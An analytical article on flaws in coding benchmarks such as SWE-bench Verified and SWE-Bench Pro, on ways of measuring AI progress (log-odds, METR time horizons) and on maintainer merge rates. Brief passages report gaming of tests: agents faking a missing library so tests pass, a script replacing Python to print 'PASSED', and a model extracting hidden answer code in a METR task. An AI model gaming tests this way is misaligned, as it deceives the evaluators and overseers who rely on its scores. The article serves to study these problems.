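SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the original pull request, so a patch can break something that another test file covers and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took 877 passing patches by three systems on SWE-bench Verified and ran all the test files in each project. They ignored failures that concerned only coding style, and tests that sometimes failed with the reference patch too. Even so, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the three systems' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

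Finding the remaining errors requires new tests. EvalPlus generated hundreds of extra inputs for each HumanEval function, but a test for a large project also needs the right file, imports and setup. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used GPT-4o to choose where in the project to add tests and to write them. They ran the tests on both the reference patch and the model's patch, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed.

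One task is to make seaborn, a library for statistical charts, fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test has missing values in both x and y. A patch by an IBM agent removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch passes the original test but fails when only x has a missing value.

The team found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests. Systems had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of them were wrong. The team also found that the software that reads the test logs could record the wrong name and miss the result when a test's name and result were on different lines. Correcting this changed the lists of graded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks but exposed only 79 wrong patches. Together, the two corrections overturned 169 passes by 45 systems, an average of fewer than four per system.

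That figure is almost certainly too low. The open-source agent OpenHands scored 53.0% in both studies, or 265 passes. UTBoost overturned six of those passes, while running the projects' existing tests overturned 19.

Wang and colleagues also searched for differences in behaviour that no existing test covers. Their tool, PatchDiff, shows a small language model both patches and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the intended behaviour.

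One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating a point with real coordinates failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, so SymPy also accepted points that had them.

If the 77 patches are typical, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and the scores were 6.4 points too high on average (the paper's abstract says 6.2). These estimates count all the undecided patches as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise the average error in the scores to about 18 points, but it would be unfair to fail a patch over something the issue left open.

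An earlier study, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger share of wrong patches. Three of the researchers independently compared 251 passing patches by GPT-4 in SWE-agent with the reference patches. They rejected 78 (31%) as incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong place, and blamed weak tests for letting them through. They excluded another 82 because the issue or its comments contained the solution.

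The study's main result, a drop from 12.47% to 3.97%, therefore combines two problems. Removing only the 78 patches that the team blamed on weak tests would lower the score to about 9%. The paper also gives a corrected score of 5.49%, which still counts 35 passes that the team didn't review.

On SWE-bench Verified, the same team rejected 25 of GPT-4's 112 passing patches (22%) because they had passed only weak tests. OpenAI's screening had looked for tests that reject valid solutions, so it did little to catch tests that were too easy to pass.

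Comparing patches by eye can also produce mistakes. The team rejected one patch that lets Django go through an ordered set in reverse. They say it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, whereas the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches seem equivalent from this description.

| Check on SWE-bench Verified | Systems | Passes judged wrong | Drop in score |
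|---|---|---|---|
| All existing project tests | Three systems | 7.8% | 4.5 points on average |
| Existing tests, new tests and a hand-checked sample | The same three | About 11% | 6.4 points on average |
| New tests and corrected reading of results | 45 systems | 169 patches in total | 0.6 to 1.4 points for the top 13 |
| Comparison by eye | GPT-4 in SWE-agent | 22% | 5.0 points |

Corrections of this size mainly affect the ranking of systems with similar scores. UTBoost changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led one called devlo by 0.8 points, but after the corrections the two tied at 53.6%. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the three systems stayed in the same order. The gap between the second and third shrank from 7.2 points to 6.4 when only patches that failed the existing tests counted as failures, and to 2.2 when every patch with different behaviour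 did.

Weak tests also explain little of the rise between these systems. Removing the 25 rejected patches lowers GPT-4's score on Verified from 22.4% to 17.4%. The best of the three later systems scored 62.2%, or about 56% after the average correction. The gain between them is about 40 points before the corrections and 38 after.

These studies cover systems that scored at most 62.2%, so they don't show how many of the newest models' passes are wrong. If the share were still 11%, Claude Opus 5's score would fall from 96.0% to about 85%.

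### Why 59.4% of 138 tasks means a ceiling of 83.6%

Overly strict tests affect strong systems most, because a weak system would have failed many of the same tasks anyway.

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 Verified tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

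| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce an unstated implementation detail | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functionality that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The Pylint task belongs in the first row. Sympy-18199, which concerns a SymPy function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, is an example of the second. The original pull request fixed three issues in the function. The task description covers only one of them, that the function misses the solution x = 0, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

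The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked for faults in the tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, where faults were most likely. o3 solved the other 362 tasks consistently, so their tests must accept some solutions that a model can find. Those tests may still be too weak. A test that accepts wrong code makes a task easier to pass, so this selection would tend to miss it.

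The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If they were all impossible and every other task were solvable, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

The best score OpenAI cited when it published the audit was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failed tasks. Faulty tasks could have caused up to 82 of those failures, so the benchmark seemed almost unable to measure further improvement.

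### How can a model score 95.0%?

Four months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, solving 475 of 500 tasks. Even if all 25 failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, it would still have solved 57 of them. The tests for 49 of the 82 enforce an unstated implementation detail (the table's first row), so the model solved at least 24 of those 49.

Part of the explanation is that many of the faulty tasks can be solved. OpenAI calls them "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. If the 31 "almost impossible" tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82 faulty tasks, which OpenAI doesn't say, the ceiling would rise to 89.8%. A thorough model might also pass some tasks by doing more than the description requires. In the SymPy task, for example, it might find and fix the other two bugs while rewriting the function.

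Models may also have memorized the missing details in training. The name `get_annotation` is in Pylint's public code, and GPT-5.2 seems to have recalled a similar detail in a Django task. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, because they had information that the descriptions left out. Memorization could explain many of the 24 tasks, but the audit doesn't cover Fable 5.

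A model can sometimes guess the detail too. Pylint's tests import other functions from the same file, including `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming style could come up with `get_annotation`. OpenAI accepts that some models might do this. But random luck isn't enough to pass 24 of the 49 tasks in the first row, since a one-in-five chance on each would yield about ten. Fable 5's score is also an average of five trials, so a single lucky run can't explain it.

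Changes in grading probably explain very little. Epoch AI says the SWE-bench developers have fixed many technical problems, such as incompatible library versions. These fixes make more tasks gradable, but they don't change tests that expect a particular function name. Anthropic is also unlikely to have graded unusually leniently, since vals.ai measured a slightly higher score for Claude Opus 5 than Anthropic did.

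The highest scores partly reflect how well a model reproduces choices that the original developers never wrote down in the issue. The available evidence doesn't show whether models remember these choices or guess them correctly.

Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. Opus 5's 96.0% is above that range as well. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed". In a review of the benchmark, it also points to the high contamination risk, the many short tasks and the strong influence of the scaffold, and warns that results may not carry over to private code.

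### Are 30% or 66% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks faulty?

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in two stages. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered those 286:

- AI agents explored each project, ran tests and studied the failed attempts. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
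- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They had to form their own opinion from the description, tests and reference patch before they saw the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's figure of "about 30%" lies between these two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults in them would raise the total.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer. Misleading prompts suggest the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. All three can make correct solutions fail. The fourth type, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete solutions pass. The engineers reported low coverage for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%, the largest difference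 between the two reviews.

If the tests for all 200 tasks on the shorter list rejected every solution, no system could score above 72.6%, yet the best reported score was already 80.3%. This is partly because low-coverage tests make some broken tasks easier to pass. Systems may also have raised their scores by looking up answers.

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded far more tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2, 480 of the 731 (66%). They counted each task once, under the fault that its main change addressed:

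| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Too high |
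| Other | 15 | 6 | – |
| Total | 391 | 89 | |

OpenAI's percentage counts tasks its reviewers judged broken, while the V2 team's counts every task it discarded or whose own files it changed. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files. For example, some scripts used to run a whole project's tests and now run only the relevant part. The old scripts could run out of time or memory but may still have graded most patches correctly.

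Without those 223 tasks, 257 remain, or 35% of the benchmark, which is close to the 249 that OpenAI's engineers found. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the two lists may not contain the same tasks and many of the V2 edits are short clarifications. The total also depends on how strict the reviewers are. An earlier automated check by the V2 team flagged 387 tasks, or 53%.

### What the V2 repairs fixed

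The V2 engineers' main rule was that if a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference patch adds, the instructions must state that behaviour without revealing how the patch implements it. In one task, a program lists the applications installed on a Mac. The test expects the name "Sample", but a model that followed the original instructions would reasonably report "Sample.app". The engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending.

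They usually discarded a task if the fault was in its tests, so only one of the 34 tasks with inadequate tests survived. They didn't rewrite hidden tests to match the instructions.

Before accepting new instructions, the team had a second engineer solve the task without seeing the original text or the reference patch, and ran the hidden tests on the result. A pass is good evidence that someone can solve the task from the instructions alone, but it doesn't prove that the tests accept every correct solution, because each check produces only one solution.

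The results also suggest that the old instructions had made the models look less capable than they were. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every earlier setup had failed 18 of them, and after the repairs all the leading systems solved 15.

Some correct patches had failed because of the grading software. In another Flipt task, a complete solution has to update a file of test data that the hidden tests also change. The old software couldn't apply the hidden tests on top of the model's edits, so it marked the patch as a failure. Faults of this kind made a total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 fail.

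The old grading software could also pass systems that hadn't solved the task, because it ran the tests in the same environment that the system had just used. The team demonstrated this with a script that changed no source code but replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The script got full marks. When Gemini, Opus 5 and Inkling couldn't download a library, they sometimes made a fake one outside their patch, which also let the tests pass. These patches failed in the clean copy that V2 uses for grading.

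V2 probably still has some weak tests. The team confirmed that every task's tests reject an empty patch and accept the reference patch, but a partial fix is harder to catch. They discarded tasks when reviewers noticed gaps in the tests. However, they don't report a search for incorrect patches that pass, like the one Wang and colleagues ran on Verified, so Opus 5's 99.4% could include some incorrect patches.

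## At which stage was progress fastest?

Progress was faster after 2024 than before on every measure that covers both periods. From similar starting points, scores passed 90% in 20 months on SWE-bench Verified and in 34 months on HumanEval. The length of software task that models can complete doubled about every three months on data since 2024, compared with every seven months over the longer record. Among models that took both repository tests, scores rose no faster on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, although SWE-Bench Pro seems to have the fastest rise overall.

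### Why percentage points mislead

Between October 2023 and August 2024, the best score on the full SWE-bench rose 18 points, from 1.96% to 20%. Over the following year, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose about 42 points, from 33.2% to 74.9%. Progress in points per year was almost twice as fast in the second period, but the success rate increased tenfold in the first period and only a little more than doubled in the second.

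Benchmark scores rise most easily in the middle of the range, where many tasks are just beyond what the models can do. Near 0%, most tasks are so hard that even a much better model solves only a few more, and near 100%, few tasks are left to solve. The scores of a steadily improving line of models therefore follow an S-shaped curve.

Benchmarks also start at different difficulties, so the same gain in points can mean very different things.

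### How long each benchmark lasted

Each score's date in this table is the model's release date, and a score above 90% counts as saturation. The times are upper limits because a system missing from the earlier score tables may have reached saturation sooner.

| Benchmark | Launch | First score | Half solved after | Above 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 28.8% | 20 months (GPT-4) | 34 months (GPT-4o) |
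| SWE-bench, later scores from Verified | October 2023 | 1.96% | 17 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 30 months (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | 7 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 20 months (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | September 2025 | 23.3% | 2 months (Claude Opus 4.5) | 10 months (Claude Opus 5, repaired version only) |

MBPP is not in the table because its late scores lack firm dates. Michels and colleagues put MBPP scores at 95% by 2024–2025 but describe the values at the top of the curve as consensus estimates.

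HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified are the fairest comparison because both started near 30%. But developers had a head start on Verified, since its tasks came from SWE-bench, which they had already worked on for ten months. Counted from the launch of SWE-bench, the climb took 30 months, almost as long as HumanEval's, though it started from a much lower score.

Models took two months to reach the halfway mark on Pro, but that is a poor measure of the pace of progress because they were already close to it when the benchmark appeared. GPT-5, which came out before the benchmark, scored 41.8% at high effort.

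### Log-odds per year

Log-odds correct for much of the distortion in percentage points. For a share p of tasks solved,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Each added unit multiplies the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks by about 2.7, which takes a model from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. If a benchmark's task difficulties follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution and models improve steadily, log-odds rise at a roughly steady rate.

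OpenAI described the rise on SWE-Bench Pro as 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The log-odds go from ln(0.233/0.767) = −1.19 to ln(0.803/0.197) = 1.41. That is a gain of 2.6 units, or 3.9 per year. (The actual interval was closer to nine months, which gives 3.6.)

OpenAI reported that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In log-odds, this is a rise from 1.09 to 1.44, a gain of 0.35, or 0.7 per year.

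By these figures, progress was more than five times as fast on Pro as on Verified, although the two periods overlap. One reason is that the first Pro score came from a run with a $2 limit per task. Starting from GPT-5's 41.8% instead lowers Pro's rate to 2.4 per year. The other is that the Pro figures include the stronger models of spring 2026, while the Verified figures stop in February. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, about seven months apart, the rate was 2.6 per year on Verified and 2.3 on Pro.

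Here are the rates for the longer series:

| Benchmark | Period | Scores | Units gained | Units per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | July 2021 – May 2024 | 28.8% to 91.0% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval | July 2021 – April 2025 | 28.8% to 99.3% | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench, full set | October 2023 – August 2024 | 1.96% to 20% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Verified | August 2024 – August 2025 | 33.2% to 74.9% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
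| Verified | August 2025 – February 2026 | 74.9% to 80.9% | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Verified | February – July 2026 | 80.9% to 96.0% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Verified, whole series | August 2024 – July 2026 | 33.2% to 96.0% | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Progress on SWE-bench now appears faster in the first ten months than in the following year, although it was slower when measured in percentage points. Much of the early gain came from the move to agents.

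The slow stretch on Verified and the burst after it depend partly on which date is used for the 80.9% score. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, achieved that score, and no model clearly beat it until April. Using the November date changes the last two rates for Verified from 0.7 and 4.2 to about 1.4 and 2.6.

Log-odds also have a weakness, because a few tasks can change them a lot when scores are near 100%. A score of 99.3% on HumanEval means about one failed problem out of 164. With three failures, the rate up to April 2025 would be 1.3 instead of 1.6.

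They also don't remove the effect of changing the task set. GPT-4o's scores of 16% on the full SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified are almost one unit apart, which is about half a year of progress at Verified's average rate. On a chart that joins the two series, this difference would look like improvement.

### What if the ceiling is below 100%?

The formula assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. If faulty tests make some tasks impossible, the unsolved share should include only the tasks that a system could still solve. If the highest possible score is c, the formula becomes ln(p / (c − p)).

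OpenAI's audit of Verified implied a ceiling of 83.6% if none of the tasks it judged faulty could be passed. At 74.9%, a model would then have had only 8.7 points left to gain, and at 80.9% only 2.7. The table shows the effect on the yearly rate:

| Period on Verified | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 98% | Ceiling 83.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 – August 2025 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| August 2025 – February 2026 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
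| February – July 2026 | 4.2 | 5.6 | Scores exceed the ceiling |

With the lowest ceiling, 83.6%, the slowdown almost disappears. A reader in February 2026 could reasonably have concluded that models were improving as fast as ever and had run out of solvable tasks. Scores rose above 90% later that year, so 83.6% was not a hard limit. But if models passed some of the faulty tasks by remembering or guessing missing details, part of the burst in 2026 did not come from better programming.

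Setting the ceiling at 98% barely changes the first two rates but raises the last by a third, because the choice of ceiling matters most when scores are highest.

### Task length as a yardstick

The third yardstick measures the length of tasks a model can complete instead of the share it solves. METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls this the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works.

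*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

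The measurement has four steps:

1. **Time people.** Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Researchers estimate the rest.
2. **Run the models.** Each model attempts each task about eight times.
3. **Fit a curve.** For each model, the team fits log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t), where t is the task's length. The fit finds the slope β and the horizon h. When t equals h, the log-odds are 0 and the success rate is 50%.
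4. **Fit the trend.** A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates, gives the doubling time.

The 80% horizons in the study are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If the factor is five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would solve 80% of tasks that take a person 24 minutes and 20% of those that take ten hours.

A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks can solve some of them every time and others never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

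Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and Kwa and colleagues estimated that they doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates with 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more instead of 14:

| Models included | Doubling time, first task suite | Doubling time, larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 197 days |
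| From 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

(The larger suite has no results for models from before 2023, so its first figure uses their old values.)

Both of METR's task suites show faster growth in recent years. But the recent doubling time fell from 109 days on the old suite to 89 on the new one, mainly because the tasks changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

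The fitted curve lets us compare growth in the horizon with log-odds gains on the other benchmarks. With the factor of five above, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 units to the log-odds on any given task. A doubling every 197 days therefore adds 1.1 units per year, and one every 89 days adds about 2.5. Log-odds rose by 1.1 units per year on HumanEval up to May 2024 and by 2.0 on Verified. The comparison is approximate because β differs between models and each benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties.

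### The same method on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also estimated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, using developers' guesses of how long each fix would take. On that benchmark, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

Part of the difference may come from the guesses. They are for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code, while METR times people who start without that knowledge. Kwa and colleagues found that the guesses were too low mainly for the easiest tasks, which makes the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too steep. Suppose a weak model's horizon is five minutes by the guesses but 20 minutes by measured times, and a strong model's is 60 minutes by the guesses and 90 by measured times. The increase is then 12-fold (3.6 doublings) by the guesses but 4.5-fold (2.2 doublings)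 by measured times.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks behind METR's main chart are unrealistic and that the people who provided the task times were a small, biased sample. If all the times are too long by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but the doubling time stays the same. Errors in the times change the trend only if that factor differs between short and long tasks.

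The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different gains in ability, depending on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The overall trend is still similar after this correction. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the points nearly matched METR's original estimates after rescaling.

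### The newest horizons

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, and the suite has few that the strongest models fail. People had completed timed runs for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so the other lengths are estimates. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that even before the warning, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artifact.

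Errors in task lengths can also inflate the highest horizons. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting these errors might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction would erase about half a doubling, or about a month and a half of progress at the 89-day rate.

Cheating makes some models even harder to place. In June, METR (2026) wrote that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

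Researchers who extend the trend often leave out the uncertain values. For example, *The Customer Is the Builder*, a 2026 paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule of excluding models with time horizons above 16 hours.

On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is slightly slower than the January figure, but the new suite has longer tasks, so the two may not be comparable.

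### Why contest ratings don't fit

The tables above omit contest programming because each contest uses new problems, so there is no fixed set to saturate, and because ratings have no maximum.

Ratings seem easy to convert because they work like log-odds. Under the Codeforces formula, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of finishing above an opponent by ten, which equals 2.3 units of log-odds. The estimated rating rose from 1258 for o1-preview in September 2024 to 2724 for the early o3 in February 2025, a gain of 8.4 units in five months. That is about 20 units per year, ten times the rate on Verified.

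The comparison fails because a rating gives the odds of beating a person, not of solving a task. Where many contestants have similar scores, solving one more problem can move a model past many of them. Converting a rating into a share of problems solved would require a fixed mix of problems and the assumption that the same problems are hard for models and people. The number of programs a system may write would also have to stay the same, and o3 chose its submissions from more than a thousand programs per problem.

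Task length isn't a useful measure for contest problems either. A contest lasts a few hours, so every problem is short by METR's measure, and the hard part is finding the idea. Many people never solve the hardest problems, and a method that averages only successful times would leave out their attempts.

### Has progress really sped up since 2024?

The strongest argument that progress accelerated is that the speedup appears in tests with different weaknesses. Both of METR's task suites show it, and o3 was significantly above the long-run trend in 2025 (p = 0.006). In programming contests, o1-preview scored about the same as AlphaCode had in 2022, and within two years OpenAI and NVIDIA systems outscored every human finalist on problems that no model could have seen. The timing also fits a change in method, since developers began training models to reason at length in 2024.

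Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), describes a METR investigation at Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers general capability, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about what caused the speedup. Public evidence for the speedup is weaker. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that progress accelerated but grants that evidence from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace.

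The case against this rests mainly on how developers build and use benchmarks. Benchmark creators want tasks that current models can attempt but mostly fail, and as Kwa and colleagues point out, they often select tasks because current models fail them. Some of those failures are bad luck, so the next model scores higher partly because it doesn't have the same bad luck. SWE-bench was an exception, with a first score so low that it took ten months to reach 20%. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro came out when coding agents already worked.

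Pro also used the same format as SWE-bench, so skills that models had learned for one carried over to the other. By late 2025, published training methods included reinforcement learning on repository repairs. Developers were already training models for a benchmark's format in 2021, when OpenAI gained nine points on HumanEval by training Codex-S on similar short functions.

Recent gains can seem larger still if models look up published fixes. If this added 14 points to the final Pro score, as in Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, the real score would be about 66%. Pro would then have risen from GPT-5's 41.8% at high effort at a rate of 1.4 units per year, slower than Verified's average. This assumption is pessimistic because Anthropic's own Pro scores show no sign of such a large effect.

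In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons for real research work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. His figures come from the company's everyday tasks, so even if he is right, progress on benchmark tasks could still have accelerated.

### Which comparisons hold on every yardstick?

Repository scores since August 2024 rose faster than function-writing scores had since 2021, but the gap in log-odds is smaller than the headline rates suggest. HumanEval's rate ranges from 1.0 to 1.6 log-odds units per year, depending on the end date and on whether GPT-4's score is OpenAI's 67% or the 85% that users reached with better prompts. For Verified, starting from the best leaderboard entry built on GPT-4o (47.2%) lowers the rate to 1.7, and assuming a ceiling of 98% raises it to 2.4. The two ranges are close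 but don't overlap. Benchmark lifespans and METR's doubling times support the same conclusion by wider margins.

Scores rose slightly faster on Verified than on Pro in log-odds when the same models took both tests. Pro's large lead in percentage points and benchmark lifespan therefore doesn't show that progress was faster there.

It is uncertain whether progress slowed in late 2025. METR's time horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 in about three and a half months, equivalent to doubling every six months. That is slower than the trend and consistent with the small gain on Verified, but the 95% intervals (117–480 and 170–729 minutes) overlap too much to confirm a slowdown.

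Progress on repository tasks may have been fastest in early 2026. The log-odds of SWE-bench Verified scores rose quickly then, but the estimated rate depends on a few dozen unsolved tasks and on the assumed maximum achievable score, and METR's older task suite could no longer measure the best models reliably.

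## Does a higher score mean more usable software?

A patch can pass the hidden tests and still not be good enough for the project to accept. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches by models from 2024 and 2025, even after METR corrected for how strictly they judged human work. Developers produce much more code with AI tools, and at one company pull requests per developer doubled. The increase in finished software is smaller. Among GitHub developers who adopted AI tools, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by about 30%.

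### Asking the maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a testing tool. These are three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, and they supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

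The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, each as a pull request on a private copy of the old code. They were not told who or what had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason. They applied their usual standards, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks no longer ran on the old code, so the maintainers had to rely on METR's assurance that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also ignored missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

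Of the 296 patches, 31 had failed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers found valid patches for only one of the 27 issues involved, so METR assumed they would reject every patch that failed. OpenAI's audit of Verified suggests that good patches fail the tests more often than this, and METR hadn't chosen the 31 at random.

### From 37% to about 55%

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 tasks, and the maintainers would have merged their patches for about 21%. The maintainers would therefore have merged about 37% of the passing patches.

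That figure makes the models look worse than they are, because the maintainers also rejected human work. METR had mixed in 47 of the original reference patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%. The test scores need no correction, since every reference patch passes the tests. After the correction, test scores are still 24.2 points higher than merge rates on average (standard error 2.7), and maintainers would merge about 55% of passing patches.

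METR's error estimates don't account for the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With only 47 patches, the baseline's 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 46% to 68%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches and accepted them more readily. If so, the baseline is too high and the corrected figures understate the models' performance.

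The gap appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon also falls from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers judge success.

### Why they said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for requesting changes:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't fix the issue, or has bugs.
- **Broken code elsewhere:** the patch fixes the issue but damages another part of the project.
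- **Code quality:** the patch is too long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch many problems of the first two kinds, but not the third.

The reasons maintainers rejected patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models in this area.

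### Did merge rates rise as fast as scores?

A straight line fitted to the five models' test scores rises about 28 percentage points a year. METR estimates that the corrected merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, which implies about 18 points a year.

METR calls the evidence weak that the merge rate rose more slowly than the test score. The difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it is significant only at the 10% level. Without GPT-5, which wasn't the top model when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score, though that result is noisy too.

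Even if the test score did rise faster than the merge rate, passing patches need not have become worse. If maintainers merged a constant 55% of passing patches, a 28-point rise in the test score would raise the merge rate by about 15 points, a difference of about 13 points. The estimated difference is slightly smaller, so the results are consistent with passing patches staying the same quality or improving slightly.

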